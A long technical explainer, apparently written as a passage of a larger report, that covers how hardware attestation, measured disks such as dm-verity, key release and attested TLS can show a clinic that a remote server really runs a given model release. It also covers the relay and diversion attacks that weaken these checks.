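An enclave in debug mode offers the clinic no real protection. On AMD's platform, the launch measurement is a hash of the initial memory contents, and a separate bit in the policy field controls whether debugging is allowed. The same software therefore produces the same MEASUREMENT whether or not debugging is allowed. A verifier that checks only this value would approve an enclave that the operator can inspect at will. Intel also reports the debug setting separately from MRTD. Amazon's approach is harder to get wrong because the registers of an enclave in debug mode are all zeros, which match no sensible reference value.

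Firmware needs a similar check, because old versions may contain flaws that attackers know how to exploit. AMD derives the signing key from the chip and a firmware version. The hypervisor can choose to report an older version than the one installed, but the firmware prevents it from reporting a newer one. An operator therefore can't make outdated firmware look current.

The host can also replace the firmware while an enclave is running, and the replacement may be an older version. AMD's report lists both the version at launch and the current version, and a careful verifier would set a minimum for each. Intel's report gives similar information about the TDX Module, Intel's software for managing the enclaves on a machine.

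A version number isn't always enough to show that a particular fix is active. AMD's report has a separate flag for CVE-2024-21944, a flaw in which two memory addresses can lead to the same place. The flag shows whether the machine has checked for such addresses since its last reset. If the clinic wants protection against that flaw, its policy has to require the flag to be set.

An enclave can also move between computers, because cloud companies migrate virtual machines for maintenance. AMD supports this through a migration agent, a second enclave that transfers the first one's state. The agent is part of the trusted computing base because a malicious agent could mishandle any state it transfers. AMD advises anyone who checks an enclave's report to check its agent's report as well.

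### Software that starts after launch

A launch measurement does not cover later changes. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, which covers the disk images used to start AWS virtual machines, a lasting change to the software alters the measurement only after the next restart. Until then, an administrator who had replaced a program could still produce the old measurement.

One answer is to start from an image that nobody can change. AWS (2025) announced attestation for its ordinary virtual machines for this use. Customers could already configure a machine to shut out their own administrators, but they could not prove to anyone that a particular machine had that configuration. The measurement now covers that configuration. If the measured image has no way to log in or install software, evidence from boot remains informative while the machine runs, assuming the software has no flaw that lets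 an attacker in.

Another answer is to keep measuring files as programs access them. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes each file, records the hash in a log, and extends the log entry into a register. As Imamura describes, the register can be one of Intel's RTMRs or, on AMD, a PCR in a virtual TPM, a software version of the measuring chip that runs inside the enclave but out of reach of its operating system. The verifier checks the log against the register and compares each file path and hash with its own rules. It could accept a range of versions of a library but reject one with a known severe flaw.

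IMA hashes only the files that its loaded policy selects, so a short log may mean that little ran or that the policy ignored most of what ran. Because it measures files, it would also miss a program that an attacker altered in memory after it had loaded. The model's weights, which usually also load after launch, need a separate check.

Containers, the packages in which operators usually distribute server software, have a method that decides in advance what may run. The open-source project Confidential Containers starts a virtual machine with a small program called a policy engine inside it. The host supplies a policy that lists the permitted container images by hash, and puts the hash of the policy itself into HOST_DATA or MR_CONFIG_ID. The policy engine hashes the policy it has received, compares the result with that field, and only then starts a container that the policy permits. Imamura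 sets out three comparisons for the verifier:

1. The launch measurement against its reference value, which shows that the genuine policy engine is running.
2. HOST_DATA or MR_CONFIG_ID against the hash of the expected policy, which shows which policy the engine loaded.
3. The image hash inside the policy against the hash of the expected container.

Without the first comparison, the other two would be useless, because an operator could put the right policy hash into HOST_DATA and start an engine that ignores policies.

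Secret Network, which offers confidential virtual machines, includes the container file directly in the launch measurement, together with the firmware, kernel, kernel command line and root file system. The container file lists the containers to start and can set their start-up options. This could settle one of the clinic's earlier worries, because if the file includes the option that limits the context window, the operator can't shorten the window to save memory without changing the launch measurement.

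### The graphics processor's own report

The measurements described so far cover the main processor and its memory. Most of the arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. Even if the enclave is measured correctly, the weights and the patient's record leave the protected area if the serving software sends them to an ordinary GPU.

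NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs each have a private signing key, fused into the chip at the factory, that neither the GPU's firmware nor the host can read. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its own state. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares that report and the measurements from an AMD or Intel enclave with a reference integrity manifest, a list of known good values. A clinic that uses the service relies on NVIDIA for both the chip and the check. The GPU's report may show that the device is genuine and in protected mode, but it does not show whether the device is using the weights of release R or those of a copy that is cheaper to run.

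Large models often run across several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the NVLink connections between them.

This protection reduces speed somewhat, mainly because the system has to encrypt the work and data it sends to the GPU. In NVIDIA's own test, on an HGX B300 system with an Intel enclave, a 397-billion-parameter model generated between 1.0% and 7.5% less text per second with protection on. The largest drop came with 128 simultaneous requests, each with about 1,000 input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 1,000 output tokens. With about 8,000 input tokens, closer to the length of a long patient record, the drop never exceeded 3.6%.

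These are a vendor's figures for one model, and NVIDIA had tuned the serving software to reduce this overhead, so an operator with older software may lose more speed. NVIDIA's table also omits the wait before the first word of an answer. If the results hold up elsewhere, though, the lost speed is a weak reason for an operator to refuse attestation, especially compared with the three quarters of the memory it could save by cheating.

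### One machine or two

A verifier that checks the processor's report and the GPU's report separately can approve a processor and GPU that aren't connected to each other. The operator could run the genuine serving software in an enclave attached to an ordinary GPU, then present the enclave's report with one from a genuine protected GPU in another rack. Both signatures would be valid and both sets of measurements would match, but the clinic's data would be in the ordinary GPU's memory, where the host may be able to read it or change the calculation.

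Secret Network's design, for example, connects the reports by including the nonce from the GPU's report in the enclave's report data, next to the fingerprint of the certificate that protects the customer's connection. A matching nonce shows that both reports belong to the same exchange, so the operator can't reuse a GPU report it saved earlier.

The nonce alone doesn't show that the GPU is attached to this machine, because the operator controls the wiring and could pass the enclave's request on to the other rack. The software in the enclave therefore has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU so that only the GPU that signed the report can decrypt it. The ordinary GPU then can't use the data it receives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a channel between an enclave on the processor and another on the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). The clinic can rely on the encryption because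 the launch measurement identifies the program that performs it. With eight GPUs, that program has to do the same for each one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator has an enclave. The data reaches it already encrypted, so programs on the main processor can pass the data along but cannot read it. There would then be no second report to match.

Many accelerators have no enclave or signing key. For these accelerators, Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss bridging, which treats the accelerator as an extension of the enclave on the main processor. In one version, features of the processor or hypervisor allow only the enclave to reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for the code that communicates with it. In the other, the whole virtual machine is the enclave, and the accelerator belongs to that machine.

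Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted and some attacks could still expose it. The second version also places an entire operating system inside the protected area, and every service it runs is another possible target for attack. Bridging also weakens the evidence of identity, because the accelerator signs nothing and the clinic has to infer its state from the software and the hypervisor that control access to it.

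AWS may be the most accessible example of the whole-machine version. Its *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machines with NVIDIA GPUs and with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips among those that support AWS's attestation service. The Nitro Hypervisor signs these machines' measurements, so the clinic again depends on Amazon, this time also for the link to the accelerator.

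### Conditions with and without evidence

A report that passes every check still covers only some of the conditions C. Temperature, for example, is a sampling setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The serving software can accept a different temperature with every request, so no hash taken at start-up can contain it. The software can record the temperature it used, and that record is more trustworthy if the launch measurement identifies the software and someone has read its code. The value is still self-reported, though, and a bug in the software could make it wrong.

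Other conditions lie outside the machine. If the model looks up a drug in an online database, its answer depends on what the database returned, and the enclave's report doesn't cover the database. AMD's report can include an identifier unique to the chip, but the operator can hide it, and it doesn't show where the chip is. A clinic that must keep its records in one country would need other evidence of location, such as an inspection of the data centre.

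The measured program partly determines what happens to the records afterwards. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design does not protect against logging by the application itself, flawed model-serving code, or a malicious virtual machine image from the model's provider. The measurement would match in each case, because the expected program is running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that Confidential Containers do not protect network connections between applications. Someone who reads the source code could find out whether the program keeps logs or sends data elsewhere, but the attestation report does not cover what the recipient does with that data.

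| Condition | Kind of evidence | Where it comes from, or why it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware version | Reported by the hardware | Version fields on AMD and Intel; Nitro Enclaves do not measure Amazon's hypervisor |
| Boot firmware and kernel | Measured | Launch measurement, and runtime registers if the kernel loads later |
| Kernel command line, which can switch off security features | Measured if the design includes it | PCR12 in AWS's service for ordinary virtual machines; the launch measurement at Secret Network |
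| Container | Measured indirectly or at launch | A policy hash in HOST_DATA or MR_CONFIG_ID, or a container file in the launch measurement |
| Debug state | Reported by the hardware | A separate field on AMD and Intel; zeroed registers on Nitro |
| GPU state | Reported by the GPU | The GPU's signed report; none for a bridged accelerator |
| Context limit | Measured or asserted | Measured only if a measured file fixes it |
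| Sampling settings | Asserted by software | They can change with each request |
| System prompt | Usually asserted by software | The operator can change it between requests unless measured code fixes it |
| Physical location | Unseen | A chip identifier does not include an address |
| External tools and databases | Unseen | They run outside the enclave |
| Data after it leaves the enclave | Unseen | The report covers the sender, not the recipient |

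## Tying the model's files to the measured environment

The clinic's third premise is that the environment in the attestation report could load only the files of release R. An ordinary launch measurement does not support this, because the server reads the 140 GB of weights from disk after the enclave has started. The operator controls the disk and could supply the 35 GB copy instead, while still running the software the verifier expects.

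Checking the developer's signature on the files beforehand would not close this gap. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves for its customers, designs for a malicious hypervisor that alters the disk after the signature check. Some measured component therefore has to control which weights the enclave accepts, or at least report which ones it loaded. The four main ways to do this each require the verifier to trust something different.

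| Remedy | What the launch evidence covers | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the machine image | Software and weights together | Whoever vouches for the image |
| Server hashes the weights at start-up | The code that computes the hash | That the code hashes the same bytes it goes on to use |
| Disk with a measured Merkle root | The root hash and the kernel that checks each read | That the server takes its weights only from this disk |
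| Encrypted weights with a controlled key | The software that may receive the key | The key's owner, its policy, and the software's refusal to serve anything else |

### Building the weights into the machine image

A developer could put the operating system, serving software and weights into one image and measure all of it. The verifier would compare a single value, which would change if anyone altered even one byte of the weights. Loading the whole image before launch would be clumsy, though, because the enclave would need more than 140 GB of memory before its first program ran, and Intel's loader would have to hash about 547 million 256-byte chunks.

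A more practical design measures a short hash that commits to the image's disk, and the kernel checks the disk against that hash while the machine runs. Tinfoil says that Confidential Containers and Amazon's attestable machine images protect their operating systems this way. The weights can then go on a separate disk just as well. Tinfoil prefers this because most of an image is the same for every model. If the weights were built in, a small security fix to the kernel would require a new image of more than 140 GB, and an operator with ten models would have to replace ten such images.

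### Hashing the weights at start-up

The serving software can also hash the weights itself and include the digest in the attestation evidence. Duddu and He describe such a system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Hashing took 58.4 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters and 65.1 seconds for one with nine billion. At that rate, hashing the clinic's 70-billion-parameter model would add about eight and a half minutes to every start.

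An operator could write a program that reports any digest the operator chooses, so the verifier has to check the measured code before trusting the digest. Imamura suggests putting the digest in the report data, one of Intel's runtime registers, or the log that Linux keeps of measured files. A register seems the safest, because later software cannot remove an entry from it.

The code must also hash the same bytes it uses. If the server reads the files once to hash them and again to load them, the operator's disk could supply release R the first time and a cheaper model the second. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The server can prevent it by copying the data into the enclave's protected memory, then hashing and using that copy. Duddu and He do this for the private inputs that users submit. The enclave in their experiments had 128 GB of memory, too little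 for the clinic's model, so a server with an enclave that size would have to hash the weights in pieces as it passed them to the GPU.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice can matter, using training data rather than weights. The task was to compute statistics over a large collection of novels. With all the data in protected memory, hashing took about 3 seconds of a 339-minute job. When the data stayed on an untrusted disk, the system had to hash each record every time it read it, and the job took 577 minutes instead of 332.

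Training programs often read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead compute a number from each record and multiply the numbers together, so the reading order doesn't affect the result. For three records d1, d2 and d3, the result is h(d1 ‖ 1) × h(d2 ‖ 2) × h(d3 ‖ 3), calculated in a large finite field. Including each record's position stops an attacker from swapping two records unnoticed. A server usually needs to read its weights only once, so the clinic's model is closer to the case where hashing adds little overhead.

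The digest covers only what the code hashes. Duddu and He's digest covers the base weights and an adapter, but not the tokenizer or the chat template. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the tokenizer separately. A clinic that relies on a hash computed at start-up should check which files in the release's manifest the hash includes.

A server that only reports a digest can load any model, and the clinic has to notice if the digest is wrong. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a way to run safety tests inside enclaves, is stricter because the enclave compares the model's hash with an earlier attested value and stops if they differ.

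### A disk that checks every read

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap leaves the checking to the operating system's kernel. It uses dm-verity, a part of Linux that compares everything a program reads from a disk with a Merkle tree. Android phones have used the same method since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. Preparing a model takes four steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of the model from Hugging Face and compares the files with the site's checksums.
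2. It arranges the files in a read-only disk image, always in the same way.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
4. The operator writes the root hash into a public configuration file, which also lists the software to run.

Tinfoil's blog post says the root hash goes on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* instead describes a command line that contains a hash of the configuration file, which in turn contains the root hash. When the enclave starts, the measured boot program checks the configuration file against the command line, then uses the root hash from the file to attach the disk of weights. The serving software starts only after that. By checking the launch measurement, the clinic therefore also checks which weights the disk may contain, although the processor never reads the weights for the measurement.

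Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) specifies SHA-256 and blocks of 4,096 bytes, so each block in the tree for the clinic's model can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes.

- Data: 140 GB ÷ 4,096 bytes = about 34.2 million blocks.
- Level 1: one hash for each data block, 128 to a block, fills 267,029 blocks.
- Level 2: the hashes of those blocks fill 2,087 blocks.
- Level 3: 17 blocks.
- Level 4: 1 block, whose hash is the root.

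The four levels together take up 269,134 blocks (1.1 GB), adding about 0.8% to the size of the model. The proportion is nearly the same for models of other sizes, because each level is 1/128 the size of the one below it and the sum 1/128 + 1/128² + … comes to 1/127.

To check one data block from scratch, the kernel hashes it and one block from each level above, for a total of five hashes. If any hash is wrong, the kernel returns an error and the serving software never receives the data. Because the kernel does the checking, Tinfoil can run an unmodified copy of vLLM, a widely used serving program.

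Tinfoil's performance figures come from its own tests. Building the disk image, which the operator does once per release, took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183 GB model, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554 GB model. Loading a model from a fast disk, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer with checking on. If the clinic's model normally loads in 70 seconds, it would need about 126, a minor delay for a server that runs for weeks between restarts. Tinfoil reports no slowdown after loading, because the weights are then in GPU memory and the server has stopped reading the disk.

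Tinfoil's *Model weights* has an example entry for Google's gemma-4-31B-it. It gives the exact version on Hugging Face, a root hash that begins 0900ca6b, and a data size of 62,578,683,904 bytes, about two bytes for each of the 31 billion weights. Anyone can run Modelwrap on the same version and compare the root hash. They should use the packaged version of the tool, since the result can otherwise depend on the versions of other programs on the computer.

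This root hash differs from the one in the developer's signed manifest, even if both cover the same files, because Modelwrap hashes a disk image and mixes in a value derived from the model's name and version. Identical files published under another name therefore give a different hash. To connect the two, someone has to check the manifest against the files that Modelwrap downloads, then confirm that those files produce the attested root hash. The clinic could do this itself with a large enough disk, or rely on an auditor who had done it.

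The clinic needs further checks to justify the word "only" in its premise. dm-verity prevents the server from reading wrong data from this disk, but the server might get its weights from somewhere else. Tinfoil's configuration file addresses this by fixing the container's hash and the start-up command, which sets where the server looks for the model. The file also sets the network rules, which matter because a server with open internet access could download another model.

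According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads when it starts) is measured only if the file includes its value. If the file lists only the name, the value comes from the individual server's settings, so an operator could change whatever the variable controls without changing any hash. The clinic, or whoever checks on its behalf, should look for variables listed only by name and find out what the software does with them.

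Modelwrap also works for weights that the owner keeps secret. Users can't rebuild the disk image without the weights, but they can see whether the root hash is the same as last month. That would be enough for a clinic that tested a private model through the same service and wants to know whether the model has changed.

Linux has a similar feature for individual files, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*. The kernel builds a Merkle tree for a file, makes the file read-only, and blocks reads of altered data. An operator could use this to commit to each weight file separately, but would need another way to fix which files the server opens.

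### Releasing a key only to an approved enclave

The last remedy encrypts the weights and gives the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains the commercial reason. A company that has spent millions of dollars training a model may want to let a customer run it on the customer's own machines without handing over a copy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a reference design in twelve steps, which come down to these:

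1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, builds and signs the serving software, and writes a policy for releasing the key.
2. The operator starts that software in an enclave.
3. The enclave asks a key broker for the key. It includes the broker's nonce in fresh evidence about the processor, GPU and software.
4. The broker compares the evidence with the policy and the reference values, and refuses if anything is out of date or unexpected.
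5. If everything matches, the broker sends the key over a secure channel. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be inside the machine image, on separate storage, or on a server from which the enclave fetches them after it starts. After any change to the serving software, someone has to approve the new measurement before the key becomes available again.

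The policy has to identify the right program. In Confidential AI's system, the launch measurement covers a whole server that may run many containers, so two containers with different software can present the same report. If the broker checked only the launch measurement, either container could get the other's key. Confidential AI therefore also identifies each container's image and start-up arguments. A container with the wrong arguments can still read the encrypted data on the disk, but it does not get the key to decrypt it.

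In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for this kind of arrangement. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the broker issues a single-use challenge, and the processor's attestation ties that challenge to a measurement of the running software and a key for the secure channel. The model's builder can also require a GPU attestation, and can withdraw access if conditions change.

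OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. So far, the public materials let outsiders check much less. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic evidence. Passing them suggests that the rules are coded correctly, but is not evidence about any particular machine.

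OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer." The model's owner learns from the broker's checks whether it is safe to hand over the key. The clinic wants to know what the server does after that, and an enclave that has received the key for release R does not have to use it. If the approved software can also read another disk, the operator could collect the key and serve a different model from that disk.

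If the owner is also the operator, it could encrypt a cheaper model with the same key, and its own broker would release the key as usual. In the clinic's case the weights are public, so the operator could encrypt the 35 GB copy with its own key.

Key release can still support a claim about the model's identity if the key works for only one set of weights and the measured software detects any alteration in the data it decrypts and refuses to serve any other weights. The clinic also needs evidence that these conditions hold. It can check the enclave itself or rely on a developer who is independent of the operator and releases the key only under these conditions.

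Tinfoil's encrypted version of Modelwrap meets the first two conditions. It derives each disk's key partly from the model's root hash, so each key belongs to one image. It also runs dm-verity on the decrypted data, because its cipher, AES-XTS, hides the data but does not detect changes. The root hash provides the evidence of identity and the encryption adds secrecy, so the clinic would not need the encryption for an open-weight model.

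### From the stored files to the computation

Suppose the clinic has good evidence that the enclave read R's files and no others. The server can still compute something different with them.

Some serving programs can round weights to fewer bits as they load them. The disk would contain 140 GB of correct files and every read would pass verification, but the GPU might hold only 35 GB of four-bit weights. The operator would still get most of the savings from rounding, because GPU memory costs far more than disk space. Measured server code can rule this out if the start-up command is also measured, as it is in Tinfoil's configuration file. The verifier has to check that the command doesn't turn on rounding, that the software doesn't round by default, and that no unmeasured variable can turn rounding on.

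An operator may also have an honest reason to use a rounded copy. In *Attestable Audits*, an enclave rounds the weights itself and signs a statement linking the original's hash to the copy's. Chantasantitam and colleagues do much the same and extend it to fine-tuning, including with adapters. The clinic would then know where the copy came from, even though Liu and Tsai found that the original weights do not determine one correct hash for it.

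In speculative decoding, a second, smaller model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, which is faster than producing them one at a time. In the standard method, the server accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the large model's probability for that token and q(x) is the small model's. If the server rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does.

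Suppose the next word can only be "daily" or "weekly". The large model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the small model gives 0.9 and 0.1. The small model drafts "daily" 90% of the time and the server accepts it with probability 0.7/0.9, so "daily" appears 70% of the time. The server accepts every drafted "weekly" (10% of the time) and replaces every rejected "daily" with "weekly" (20% of the time), so "weekly" appears 30% of the time and both frequencies match the large model's probabilities.

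With this rule, the small model affects the speed but not the distribution of answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the clinic can ignore the small model's hash. But an operator could loosen the rule to accept more drafts, which would save time and make the answers more like the small model's. This change would not alter any hash of R's files. The rule is part of the server's code and settings, so a verifier who has checked both can exclude the looser version.

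Adapters are harder to exclude if the server can load them while it runs. Duddu and He's system hashes only at start-up, so its digest would not include an adapter loaded afterwards. The measured code therefore has to refuse new adapters or record each one. In Tinfoil's example configuration, outside requests can reach only the functions that produce answers, list the models and report whether the server is working, so a request to load an adapter would not get through. The verifier should also check that the configuration gives nobody administrative access to the enclave, since an administrator might find another way to load an adapter.

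After loading, the weights stay in GPU memory, where neither a start-up hash nor dm-verity checks them again. The host is the most obvious threat to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs, used with an Intel enclave, protect the weights in GPU memory too. Older hardware protects less, and Tinfoil requires customers who use several H100 or H200 GPUs together to accept unencrypted connections between them.

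Software inside the enclave could also overwrite the weights. A verifier can largely rule this out by checking that the measured server has no function for replacing the weights while it runs, provided the server has no flaw that lets an attacker take control. Checking the code can't rule out a hardware fault or an attack by someone with physical access to the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another, from their guarantees.

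*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU itself and joining the result to the enclave's attestation. GPUs can compute many hashes in parallel, so a server might be able to repeat the check periodically. Each check would show that the weights were intact at that moment. A server may divide the weights among eight GPUs and rearrange them for speed. The bytes in GPU memory would then no longer match the files, so the check would need its own reference value.

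## Tying one answer to the attested server

The clinic's fourth premise is that the answer came from the environment in the report. An operator could pass every check described so far on one honest server and still send the clinic's requests to a cheaper machine. To rule this out, the clinic has to connect the report to the exchange in which it sends a patient's record and receives a summary. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states the requirement that the environment the client approves must be the one that receives its plaintext. The clinic also needs the summary to come from that environment.

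### A key made inside the enclave

The enclave usually includes its public key in the report data, so the clinic can check that its encrypted connection ends in that enclave. Alternatively, the enclave can sign each answer, and the clinic can check the signature with that key.

Most online services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. Attested TLS adds the enclave's report to this handshake. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how their confidential computing platform, Cocos AI, does this. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce in its first message. The software in the enclave creates a new key pair for the connection, puts the 64-byte hash SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce) in the report data,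 and sends the signed report inside the server's certificate. The client recomputes the hash from the certificate's public key and its own nonce, and checks that it matches the report data.

The report needs a fresh nonce from the client as much as it needs the key. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an attacker who steals the keys of one connection to an enclave. Normally the damage ends with that connection, but without a client nonce the attacker can keep presenting the same report from a fake server, and every later client will accept it. Trail of Bits says that Meta, which built the system, has addressed this.

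### One report, two machines

In a relay attack, the clinic connects to an impostor, which passes along a genuine report from an honest server. The clinic then verifies one machine but sends the patient's record to another. If the report data contains only the clinic's nonce, the impostor can forward the nonce to the honest server, which will put any nonce it receives into a report. If the report data also contains the server's public key, the impostor needs the matching private key, which should never leave the enclave.

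The arithmetic of the handshake shows why a stolen key defeats the check. The clinic and the server use Diffie-Hellman to agree on a shared secret. In a small example, the public numbers are 23 and 5. The clinic picks 6 as its private number and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The server picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own private number, mod 23, and both get the shared secret, 19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2. Real systems use far larger numbers, so an eavesdropper can't work out the private numbers from the ones sent.

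An impostor between the clinic and the enclave could choose the private number 13 and send 5¹³ mod 23 = 21 to both. The clinic would then compute 21⁶ mod 23 = 18 and the enclave 21¹⁵ mod 23 = 7, so each would share a secret with the impostor but not with the other. The server's signature on the handshake would normally expose this, but an impostor with the server's stolen private key can produce a signature that matches the public key in the genuine report. The report contains neither 7 nor 18, so the clinic can't see that its secret differs from the enclave's.

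In a related attack, called diversion, an attacker redirects the client from the machine it meant to reach to another that runs the same software and has the same measurements. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, found diversion attacks in two protocols, one of them Intel's. Diversion alone barely weakens a claim about which model ran, because both machines run release R. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion becomes a threat when someone can physically attack the other machine.

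### Seven ways to bind a report

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed seven choices of report data for systems that send the report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that takes an abstract description of a protocol and searches for attacks on it.

| | Contents of the report data | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's ordinary TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
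| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value computed from the start of the handshake | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |

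Suppose the client accepts evidence *ev* in a session with secret x, and the server issued *ev* in a session with secret y. A sound binding guarantees that x = y. In the toy example, x is 18 and y is 7. Sardar and colleagues tested this property for three secrets from successive stages of a connection: the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts the client's data (here, the patient's record). A binding to the data key implies a binding to the two earlier secrets.

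None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The deployed systems did not achieve even the weakest binding, to the Diffie-Hellman secret, and Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge this about their own product. But for the methods that include the server's public key, the attack works only if the private key has leaked. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official entry for the flaw, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and states this condition. It lists physical access to the server and side channels as ways to extract the key. Side channels are clues, such as timing, that leak from a running processor.

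Some press coverage, such as Damore's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, omitted the condition. Van Lare (2026) replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of binding a report to a connection, but that the hardware's own evidence is still valid. His employer, Anjuna, sells a competing design, but the NIST entry supports him on this point.

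The condition should reassure the clinic less than it reassures most customers. A company worried about outside hackers can treat the need for physical access as a serious obstacle, but the clinic wants protection from the operator, who may own the building. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a machine also prove that it belongs to an organisation trusted to prevent physical attacks. This would help if the operator rents its servers from a large cloud company, but if the operator owns them, that organisation would be the operator itself, whose honesty is in question.

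### How the affected developers responded

Sardar and his co-authors reported the weakness privately in October 2025, and the CVE entry followed on 26 March 2026. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding. They point out that Cocos AI uses a new key for every connection and that an attacker must first break the enclave's memory protection, but agree that a design shouldn't depend on one assumption. According to the March entry, no patch existed. CVEFeed's *CVE 2026 33697* (2026) reproduces an April revision that lists only versions before 0.9.0 as affected, so a later version probably contains a fix.

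*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) records that in July the Consortium's project closed its code repository, the IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published a warning about Contrast. In September, Privasys, another developer, abandoned attestation during the handshake. The researchers judged that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month. Their timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta.

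Sardar and colleagues count 14 published notices, but there are fewer separate flaws because three of the notices describe the same Cocos AI weakness in different databases. Another notice concerns container images that Contrast failed to recognise as substitutes. One of the later Cocos AI notices describes a flaw that may worry the clinic more than the original. On AMD machines, the checking program could accept a report whose report data was empty or missing. The client would then skip the comparison, so an impostor could pass without stealing a key.

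### Sending the report after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake is finished. By then both sides have all the session's secrets, so the enclave's software can put a value derived from them into the report data. In the toy example, the enclave would report a value derived from 7, the clinic would expect one derived from 18, and the check would fail even if the impostor had the private key. The method works because the measured software reports only on connections it holds itself.

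The drawback is that the encrypted connection opens shortly before the client has verified the server at the other end. The clinic's software has to hold back the patient's record until the attestation report arrives and passes. A program that sent the record as soon as the connection opened would lose the protection of attestation.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is addressing this problem, but its participants disagree about the remedy. One proposal, EXPAT, sends the report after the handshake. Another keeps it inside the handshake with new report data and adds a second report later. Sardar and colleagues object that the new report data still contains no shared secret, and that the later report makes the earlier one unnecessary. They have also proposed a repair that changes the server's signature on the handshake, but by their own analysis it binds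 the report only to the key for handshake messages, not to the later key that protects the patient's record.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which aims to spare operators the burden of changing TLS software by binding evidence to a session without altering the service. The paper's tests so far cover enclaves from the Chinese processor maker Hygon and three kinds of client.

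### A router with its own report

Many customers reach models through a router. Even if the clinic's connection is perfectly bound to an enclave, that enclave may contain only the router and not the model.

The attested router by Xie and colleagues gives no evidence about the provider it sends requests to. Its measured code fixes which providers it can contact, but the untrusted host still chooses which of the host's accounts with a provider handles each request. The router adds about six milliseconds per request.

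A client can easily mistake a router's attestation report for the model server's. Phala's *Attestation report* documents one such router, a gateway that runs in an Intel enclave. The caller sends a 32-byte nonce, and the report data commits to the nonce and to the gateway's keys for TLS, encrypted requests and receipt signing. Phala still supports an older web address for programs written for earlier versions, but that address now returns the gateway's report instead of the model server's. A program that checks only for a valid signature from Intel's hardware would not detect the change, though comparing measurements would reveal it. Phala now puts its evidence about the model's server in the receipt for each response and in a separate record of the attested session.

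The clinic can extend the evidence to the model in two ways. The router's measured code can check the model server's report and forward nothing if the check fails. This method requires the clinic to rely on that code and on the router's reference values. Alternatively, the clinic can encrypt its request with a key from the model server's report. The router then can't read the record, so the clinic doesn't need to trust the router with it.

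### A receipt for each answer

An encrypted connection doesn't let the clinic prove to anyone else what the server answered. Both ends hold the same keys, so the clinic could have written any message in its own log. The enclave solves this by signing an inference receipt, a record that links one request and its response to a model hash and an attestation report.

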